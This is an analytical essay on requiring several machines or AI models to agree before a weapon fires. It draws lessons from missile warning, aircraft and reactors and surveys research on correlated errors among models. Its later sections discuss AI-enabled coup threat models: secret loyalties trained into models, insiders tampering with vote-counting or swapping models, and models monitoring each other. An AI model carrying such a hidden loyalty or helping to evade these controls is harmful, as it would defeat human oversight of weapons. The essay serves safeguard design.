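Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Geneva texts require machines to agree before a weapon fires. Engineers have required similar agreement between machines in missile warning, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, often where decisions must be made in minutes or milliseconds. Their experience is the nearest thing to a test of whether requiring agreement works under time pressure.

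### Two kinds of sensor

American officers who watch for nuclear attack seek confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physical effects, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket plume but gives no radar echo, while falling space debris can resemble a missile on radar without a preceding launch for the satellites to detect. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this cross-check a "fundamental and critical design feature".

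The second sensor reports much later than the first. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a land-based missile, which flew for about 30 minutes, while the northern radars gave about 15. In *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues report that planners allowed at least five minutes to launch a counterstrike. A president who waited for radar would therefore have had about 10 minutes to decide, instead of 20 or more. For missiles launched from submarines, the coastal radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes of warning, which would have left the president two minutes at most to decide, and possibly none.

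The satellites must be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up many harmless events. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Between January 1979 and June 1980, only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none reached the level that would have brought in the president.

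### The false alarms of 1979 to 1983

One of the four was a radar error. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979), military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, describes a 4 a.m. call on 3 October 1979. A west coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Procedure technically required the duty officer to involve Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer did not do so because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. A second radar could have misidentified the same debris, so a satellite detecting no launch would have been better evidence that no missile was coming.

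On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a massive Soviet attack got into the live computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Brzezinski. Other command posts received some sensor data directly, and within a minute their officers noticed that it did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officers dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Meanwhile, fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

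A faulty chip caused three more false alarms in May and June 1980 by inserting 2s where messages should have had zeros. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to President Carter, gives a timeline for 3 June. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines, although NORAD's own screens showed nothing. The threat assessment conference ended after 32 minutes. Brown explained that the command had crews start their engines even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because bombers on the ground might not survive a real attack. Sensors therefore had to agree before an attack was treated as real, but not before the command took precautions.

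Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report that 2,200 missiles had been launched. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the 3 a.m. call better, because that day's alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

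In these computer failures, the cross-check was quick because working satellites that detected nothing gave immediate evidence against an attack. A false alarm from the satellites themselves is harder to check, since radar cannot refute it for several minutes. The Soviet Union had one in September 1983, when its new warning satellites reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction without waiting for radar, later explaining that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far in crediting his doubt alone with stopping a launch. His second source of evidence was his own judgment of what an attack would look like, which would have failed if the satellites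 had falsely reported a thousand missiles.

### A rule for analysts, not for presidents

Dual phenomenology is required at one stage of attack warning. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that signals of an attack on the United States "must satisfy dual phenomenological criteria" before analysts assess them as a viable threat. According to a U.S. Air Force publication, satellite warnings "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

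No comparable rule binds the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch and may do so on any evidence. Falcone and colleagues describe a policy, adopted in 1979, of keeping the option to launch while under attack. The president can use this option before anyone has conclusively established that the warning is real. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, believed that it weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming an attack. That is plausible, because a plan to launch within minutes leaves little time to wait for radar, but it is not evidence that anyone stopped requiring a second sensor. After the 1980 alarms, the Air Force tightened its procedure. Bomber commanders had previously alerted their crews on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, they first had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data.

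The military has accepted weaker confirmation for shorter-range missiles. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a 2011 instruction that may since have changed. For missiles aimed at troops in a region, the instruction put speed ahead of certainty and accepted more false reports. This is reasonable, since a false report may only send soldiers to a shelter. In peacetime, operators also had to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before releasing a regional warning. The site commander could reduce this to one action in a crisis, when mistakes would be most dangerous, even though skipping the second can have saved only a moment.

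Newer weapons could delay radar confirmation further. Chambers and colleagues expect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons to reduce the time for a response, and the Department of War reported that General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, gave Congress a similar warning about hypersonic weapons. Their low flight paths are more of a problem than their speed. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* notes that they could fly below the horizon of ground radars, and describes plans for more than 100 new satellites to track them. If those satellites also rely on infrared, two of them could confirm each other's track without meeting the original test, because both would be detecting heat. The requirement could then lose much of its value even though officers still spoke of two sources. No public evidence shows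 that this has happened.

### Computers that vote in milliseconds

Flight-control computers check that they agree so quickly that pilots never wait for it. Four of the space shuttle's five computers ran the same software during launch and landing. According to James Tomayko's NASA history *Computers in Spaceflight* (1988), whenever one of them took in data, sent a command or changed tasks, it signalled the others and waited up to 4 milliseconds for matching signals. If one computer did not respond, the rest continued without it and alerted the crew. If a second computer became faulty, the other two could still outvote it. Once only two remained, a mismatch would show that one was wrong, but not which.

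A software bug could have disabled all four of the shuttle's main computers at once, so NASA had a different company write the software for the fifth. On 10 April 1981, shortly before the shuttle's first launch, a small timing fault kept the fifth computer from synchronising with the others, and NASA postponed the flight for two days. The disagreement had a safe result because the shuttle was still on the ground and could stay there.

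An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers provide a simpler form of control to fall back on. In many Airbus flight computers, one channel calculates a command and another, with different software, checks it. If the two differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects and another takes over. After enough failures, the pilots lose the automatic protections and control the aircraft more directly. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers and can use the middle of their three answers. If they calculate 4.9, 5.0 and 12 degrees of movement, it uses 5.0, so the faulty 12 has no effect. A decision whether to fire has no middle value, so a weapon with several computers would have to count their votes instead.

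### How a reactor counts votes

Reactor protection systems use voting. Three or four channels measure a quantity such as pressure, and if at least two readings pass a limit, the system shuts the reactor down. In a common design, it cuts power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core. A power failure also makes the rods fall.

Raising the quorum reduces false shutdowns but increases missed dangers. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real dangers, gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and fails independently of the others.

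| Channels needed for shutdown | Dangers missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

When a channel fails, the plant's licence conditions specify what operators must do and by when. With four channels, they may be able to bypass the broken one, so that two of the remaining three must agree to shut the reactor down. They can also set the broken channel permanently to "danger", and then any one of the others can trigger a shutdown. That makes false shutdowns more likely, but these mainly cost money.

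The same fallback would be reckless in a weapon, because agreement there would trigger the more violent action rather than the safer one, as it does in a reactor. A broken model set to "danger" would always count as a vote to fire. Setting it to "hold fire" would require both remaining models to agree, instead of any two of three, and would raise missed threats from 0.03% to 2%. A commander who lost one of three models during an attack would therefore have a strong reason to let a single remaining model decide.

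Agreement between channels also achieves nothing if the equipment that acts on it fails. On 25 February 1983 the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey correctly signalled a shutdown, but the two circuit breakers that should have cut the power both stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a shutdown at almost the same moment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with stricter maintenance requirements, and in 1984 it strengthened the demand for independent equipment by ordering plants to install backups of a different kind.

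### When separate systems make the same mistake

The two breakers at Salem had a shared error, a fault that defeats supposedly independent systems together. Even a few shared errors remove much of the benefit of voting. In the two-of-three example, three independent channels together miss 0.03% of dangers. If one in ten of each channel's misses is common to all three, the figure rises to about 0.12%. Adding more channels of the same kind could not bring it below 0.1%.

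In software, separate teams can write programs for the same task and have the programs vote on the answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a reference program.

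The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. Had the failures been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. The published counts also allow an estimate of how much voting would have helped, if any two failing programs outvote a correct third:

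| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | About 700 |
| Three programs voting, if independent | About 1 |
| Three programs voting, as they really failed | About 37 |

Voting made failure about 19 times rarer, a worthwhile improvement, but it would have made failure more than 600 times rarer if failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's safety.

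Some of the shared failures came from the same slip. Several programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not once a computer rounds the numbers. Others made different mistakes that happened to matter in the same awkward cases. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained mathematically in 1985 why this should be expected. If *θ* is the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular case, then across all cases

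*chance that two programs both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ*

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Suppose each program fails on 1% of cases. If the failures are spread evenly, two programs fail together on 0.01% of cases. If all the failures fall in the hardest tenth of cases, where each program fails 10% of the time, the two fail together on 0.1% of all cases, even if the programmers had no contact with each other.

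Algirdas Avižienis, who pioneered this kind of programming at UCLA, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed their methods for keeping teams apart and removing faults before the programs vote. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never concluded that voting was useless. The critics have a point about the exact numbers, since professionals working on another problem might share fewer errors. A "failure" in the experiment could also be a mistake in any of 241 outputs, not necessarily in the decision to launch. But even with better methods, some cases would still be harder than others. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued more hopefully in 1989 that if teams use deliberately different methods, one team's hard cases may be easy for another, and joint failures could become even rarer than independence predicts.

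Sensors can share an error even when the software is sound. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze at similar readings on a Lufthansa Airbus climbing away from Bilbao. The computers used the two that agreed, rejected the third, which was correct, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. The pilots needed a way to overrule the majority vote, and they later did so by switching off the units supplying the bad data, which put the computers into a simpler mode.

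### Why agreement lasted, and what a weapon lacks

| | Delay while seeking agreement | If the machines disagree | Outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | 10 to 15 minutes for radar | Analysts do not confirm an attack, but the president may still act | None |
| Airliner controls | Milliseconds | The aircraft flies on with fewer computers or simpler controls | Aviation authorities |
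| Reactor shutdown | A fraction of a second | Operators can shut down if in doubt | Nuclear authorities |

The requirement to agree held up best where it added almost no delay. A pilot gains nothing by removing a comparison that takes 4 milliseconds, but a president facing a real attack could double the time left to decide by not waiting for radar. Fixed rules for handling failed channels also helped, because crews did not have to invent an exception during an emergency.

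Regulators also kept manufacturers and operators from dropping the requirement to save money, though not reliably. They certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a function that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing changed the function to compare both sensors and switch off if they disagreed. Armed forces mostly certify their own weapons, so an officer who wanted to relax a quorum might need only another officer's permission.

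The hardest condition for a weapon to meet is a safe result when the machines disagree. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, points out that in nuclear war, launching on a false warning and failing to respond to a real attack are both disasters. He would let the president order a response that begins only after a few hours, and cancel it if the warning proves false. If the attack is real, the response goes ahead even if the president is dead. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option of a prompt launch because they think it helps deter an attack. Winnefeld would also keep it, for cases where the president is certain.

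Winnefeld's delay works because submarines can still retaliate hours later. A ship under missile attack cannot put off its response in this way, so neither firing nor holding fire is safe if its models disagree. The closest it could come to a recallable order would be to launch an interceptor at once and destroy it in flight if the models still disagree, as the sailors in the Aegis demonstration did with their own missile. This would gain only the seconds the interceptor takes to arrive, and it would not work for guns, because their shells cannot be stopped after firing.

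## Required agreement among AI models

Engineers build voting into reactors and flight computers mainly to tolerate component failures. People who want to divide control of military AI worry more about deliberate misuse, such as a coup. A coup has always needed some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. If machines replaced enough of those soldiers, whoever controlled the machines might be able to seize power without the cooperation of either group.

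### Who wants to divide control

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways such a coup could happen. A head of state might insist that military AI obey one person. Someone at an AI company might train a "secret loyalty" into a model, which ordinary testing could miss. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might seize many systems at once.

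Their remedies divide control among people and among suppliers. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders should pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and a court might also have a veto. Several independent AI projects should supply the models that design and pilot the weapons, so that one subverted supplier could not carry out a coup alone. Davidson and colleagues call this "balance of production" and warn that separate weapons companies provide little protection if they all rely on the same project's AI. They also suggest that rival projects' systems could monitor each other in high-stakes settings.

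Davidson and colleagues' rules for military AI do not require several models to agree before a weapon fires. Under balance of production, each weapon could still run on one model. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of an army's armed drones. A supplier with a secret loyalty would control its third, and the rest of the army would have to stop it. That might be too late, since Davidson and colleagues cite successful coups by 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. If every drone instead needed two of the three suppliers' models to agree, the disloyal supplier could not fire any of them by itself. Required agreement goes further than the report's rules, but it means running several models for each decision.

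The White House's reason for wanting several suppliers is to avoid what NSPM-11 calls "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from more than one company. A military that already runs three companies' models could set up a quorum more easily than one that runs a single model. But the memorandum does not require those models to agree, or even to work on the same decision.

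One clause might even conflict with a rule that all the models must agree. It requires officials to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Under the agreement rule, a company could block an attack by training its model to refuse. The government could reply that it had chosen this safeguard knowingly, but an official who disliked the rule could cite the clause against it.

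### How long the models take

The most capable general-purpose models are too slow for missile defence at their maximum settings. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score for general ability. At its maximum setting, the model takes about 198 seconds to begin answering. In the earlier example, slow sea-skimming missiles left 62 seconds for a decision, and fast ones left 13.

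Models answer much sooner if they think less. In a slightly older edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra took 348 seconds at its maximum setting and 2.6 seconds at its low one, but its ability score was 57 at maximum and 43 at low. Some of the fastest small language models in the newer edition begin to answer in 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. "Fire" or "hold" is a one-word answer, so the time to begin matters more than the time to finish. These figures come from commercial services, so models on a ship's own computers could be faster or slower.

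Unusually slow answers can also delay a quorum. Fronset's *How Long Will This Take?* (2026) gives a median of 5 seconds across 699,136 calls to AI models, but the slowest tenth took 51 seconds or more. Fronset is a vendor reporting its own figures, and its calls ranged from labelling a language to writing analysis, so response times for a single military task would probably vary less. Still, if each of three models independently ran late one time in ten, a unanimous answer would be late 27% of the time. A two-of-three answer would be late only 2.8% of the time, because it doesn't have to wait for the slowest model.

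Small models that run on the weapon itself can be much faster. In *Project SCOUT*, Yousuf, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a drone that uses its camera to find an intruding drone and then moves to block it. Its detector takes 7.9 milliseconds to analyse an image, and the whole detection step takes 20.8 milliseconds, not counting the time the image takes to arrive from the camera. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers about 19 metres in those 20.8 milliseconds. Running three such detectors in parallel would add almost no delay.

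A camera can add more delay than the model that processes its images. *FlyPose* (2026) describes a system that detects people from a drone and estimates their poses. Its model needs about 20 milliseconds, but each image reaches the model about 300 milliseconds after the event. Three models using the same camera could share that delay, along with the camera's errors.

A detector of this kind can find a drone in a picture, but it cannot judge whether an order to attack a parliament building is lawful. Models that might judge such an order need seconds or minutes, and there is usually that much time before an attack on a building. An ambiguous aircraft approaching a ship is the difficult case, because it requires careful judgment within seconds.

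### How often different models make the same mistake

Companies already use AI models to check other models, so researchers have measured how often the checker and the model it checks err together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent, since two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

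A decision to fire has only two answers, so two wrong models always agree. The value of requiring agreement therefore depends on how often the models are wrong at the same time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

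These questions are hard to use as a test of reliability because even people often disagree about the answers. The problem persists in mathematics, which leaves less room for opinion. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test. That was only 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. On programming tasks, which Chen checked by running the code, the figure was 7.9%.

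Voting can even be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Forecasting is closer to guessing what an approaching pilot intends. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

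Tests with images are more encouraging. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to click on a particular item in a screenshot. When one model clicked in the wrong place, a different model repeated the error 29% to 48% of the time, while the original model repeated it 64% to 83% of the time when asked again. A second model caught 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, compared with only 17% when GPT-6.1 was asked again, but the second model also raised more false alarms.

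*HiBug2* (2025) compares four programs that find objects in pictures, as a detector on a drone might. The researchers sorted the pictures into groups and found the tenth of the groups on which each program did worst. Those groups overlapped by 86% on average. Two programs can struggle with the same kind of picture without failing on the same individual picture, so this is weaker evidence than a count of joint errors. But it fits Eckhardt and Lee's point that some cases are hard for everyone.

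None of these researchers tested models on radar tracks or decisions to fire, but their results still make it unsafe to assume independence without measuring it.

### Better models or more varied ones?

For two models with the same error rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their errors, a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use becomes

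*chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

If two models are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.04% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both will be wrong 0.55% of the time, almost 14 times as often.

Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. Yet choosing models from different families lowered the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly.

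Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. That need not make a quorum less reliable, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 2% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong about 1% of the time. A military that wants fewer accidents might therefore do better with three excellent models than with three chosen for their differences.

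Varied suppliers are still useful against an insider with access to only one company, however similar the models' honest mistakes are.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately. If two models each accept both "this track is hostile" and "this track is not hostile", both must be wrong about one of them. A navy could run this check on real tracks whose identity it never learned. But the check misses shared errors when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the tests, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers.

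### Three models deciding whether to fire

Suppose three models examine every track. Each responds in time for 95% of tracks, detects 98% of real threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless tracks. These figures are invented for illustration. If the models are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Enough answers arrive in time | Real threats missed | Harmless tracks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
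| One model decides | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| All three must agree | 85.7% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three must agree | 99.3% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The last two columns leave out late answers. If a late answer counts as a refusal to fire, a single model misses 6.9% of real threats, a unanimity rule misses 19.3% and a two-of-three rule misses 1.4%. An officer would have a strong case that unanimity would lose ships, but the same objection to the two-of-three rule would be weak because that rule misses fewer threats than a single model does.

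Now suppose that the models' errors have a correlation of 0.26. Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often three or more models all fail, so the result depends on where the overlap comes from. If it comes from a common cause, such as a misleading radar picture, the error rates become:

| Rule | Real threats missed | Harmless tracks attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 2% | 2% |
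| All three must agree | 4.9% | 0.53% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.59% | 0.59% |

With this overlap, unanimity would allow about 53 wrongful attacks per 10,000 harmless tracks, whereas with independent models it would probably allow none. It would be hardly safer than requiring two of three models to agree, yet would miss about eight times as many real threats. If the overlap instead affected a different pair of models each time, unanimity could still prevent almost every wrongful attack, while the two-of-three rule could allow attacks on up to 1.6% of harmless tracks. A navy would need to measure how often all its models failed together before choosing between the rules.

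An insider who wants a weapon to fire must corrupt two models under a two-of-three rule and all three under unanimity. But an insider who wants to stop it from firing has to corrupt only one model under unanimity, which would be a serious weakness in a ship's defences.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials have already criticized one outside limit on military AI, partly on grounds of speed. The limit was a supplier's terms of use, not a requirement that models agree. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

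*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a conversation from early December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official gives a similar account, but says the question was about an intercontinental ballistic missile and came up at a meeting in January 2026.

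Anthropic called the alleged answer "patently false". A spokesman said that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence, and people familiar with its position said it had offered an explicit exception. The sources for the alleged answer are unnamed, so it is hard to tell what Amodei said.

According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael later described a scenario in which the United States had only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that a human operator might not be able to make out the target, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. By his account, Anthropic agreed to an exception for the missile and then to another for a drone swarm. Michael rejected this approach, saying "exceptions doesn't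 work", because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

A crew could not reasonably call a company during a 90-second engagement, but an exception agreed beforehand adds no delay. Michael's objection to exceptions was really about who decides in cases nobody has listed, and he had a point, because a crew facing a new kind of attack cannot wait for lawyers to amend a contract. Working by exception is still possible, since the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 relies on exemptions written in advance. Michael wanted the government, not a company, to have the final say. Anthropic said it set its limit because current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and the 90-second scenario does not address that concern.

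When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. A government could use the same power to change which models are in a quorum. If it removed the supplier whose model refused most often, the rule would still formally apply, but the remaining models would be more likely to agree with the government.

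### Ways to design the rule

A rule requiring agreement has to specify when the models vote and what happens if they do not reach a quorum. Each choice gives insiders, such as an officer, a contractor, a supplier's employee or a head of state, a different opportunity to exploit the rule.

**Agreement on each shot** is the strictest design, because the models vote on every engagement. An insider who controls one model out of three cannot make the weapon fire, but could still deceive all three with a false track if the models share data. An insider could also tamper with the component that counts the votes, or replace two models during an update. To guard against such replacements, Davidson and colleagues recommend that staff take a digital fingerprint of each model after training, keep copies in several safe places and check regularly that it has not changed, though they discuss this for AI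 companies rather than weapons.

Under **agreement before activation**, the models vote in advance to approve an automatic mode for a particular area, period and type of target, and the weapon then fires without consulting them again. This leaves time to use the most capable models, even Claude Fable 5.2, which needs 41.5 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. An Aegis captain similarly decides in advance when activating if-then statements. An insider could get approval for a genuine defensive mission, then keep the mode on after the threat had passed or move the weapon elsewhere. Approval that expires quickly and applies only within fixed coordinates would limit this, provided the insider could not alter the weapon's clock or its record of its own position.

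**A veto by any model** lets the weapon fire unless one of the models objects within a set time. If the three models are independent and as reliable as in the example, they would all fail to stop an attack on a harmless track only about 0.03% of the time. But an insider who cut the models' links or overloaded their computers would block every objection, and the weapon would fire. The same sabotage would stop a weapon that needed the models' approval from firing. A head of state planning a coup would therefore find a veto easier to defeat, while a foreign agent who wanted to leave a ship defenceless would prefer an approval rule.

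**A deadline after which one model may act** addresses the fear that a ship will be lost because a computer responds too slowly. If the models have not reached a quorum in, say, five seconds, a designated model decides alone. An insider would then need only to control that model and delay the others. In the example, late answers alone would trigger this fallback 14.3% of the time under unanimity but only 0.7% of the time under two of three, which is rare enough to investigate. Choosing the fallback model at random would make it harder for an insider to corrupt the right one. The system would also need to prevent commanders from shortening the deadline by themselves, since most large models would not answer within half a second.

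**Exemptions for defence against objects** would let weapons shoot down missiles and drones without a quorum. These exemptions address the argument from speed where it is strongest, and Anthropic says it offered something similar. But they would leave some weapons under the control of a single model. An insider could label a crewed helicopter as an object, just as "materiel" in Directive 3000.09 can cover a speedboat with people aboard. The insider might also take a gun that normally protects a base from drones and aim it at a crowd.

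The exemption would be safer if it covered only uncrewed targets flying towards the defended site and if the gun's mounting physically prevented it from firing at the ground. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest another limit, a ban on AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens. With that ban in the exemption, a government could keep fast missile defences at home without gaining an exempt weapon to use against its opponents, unless an insider could disable the ban too.
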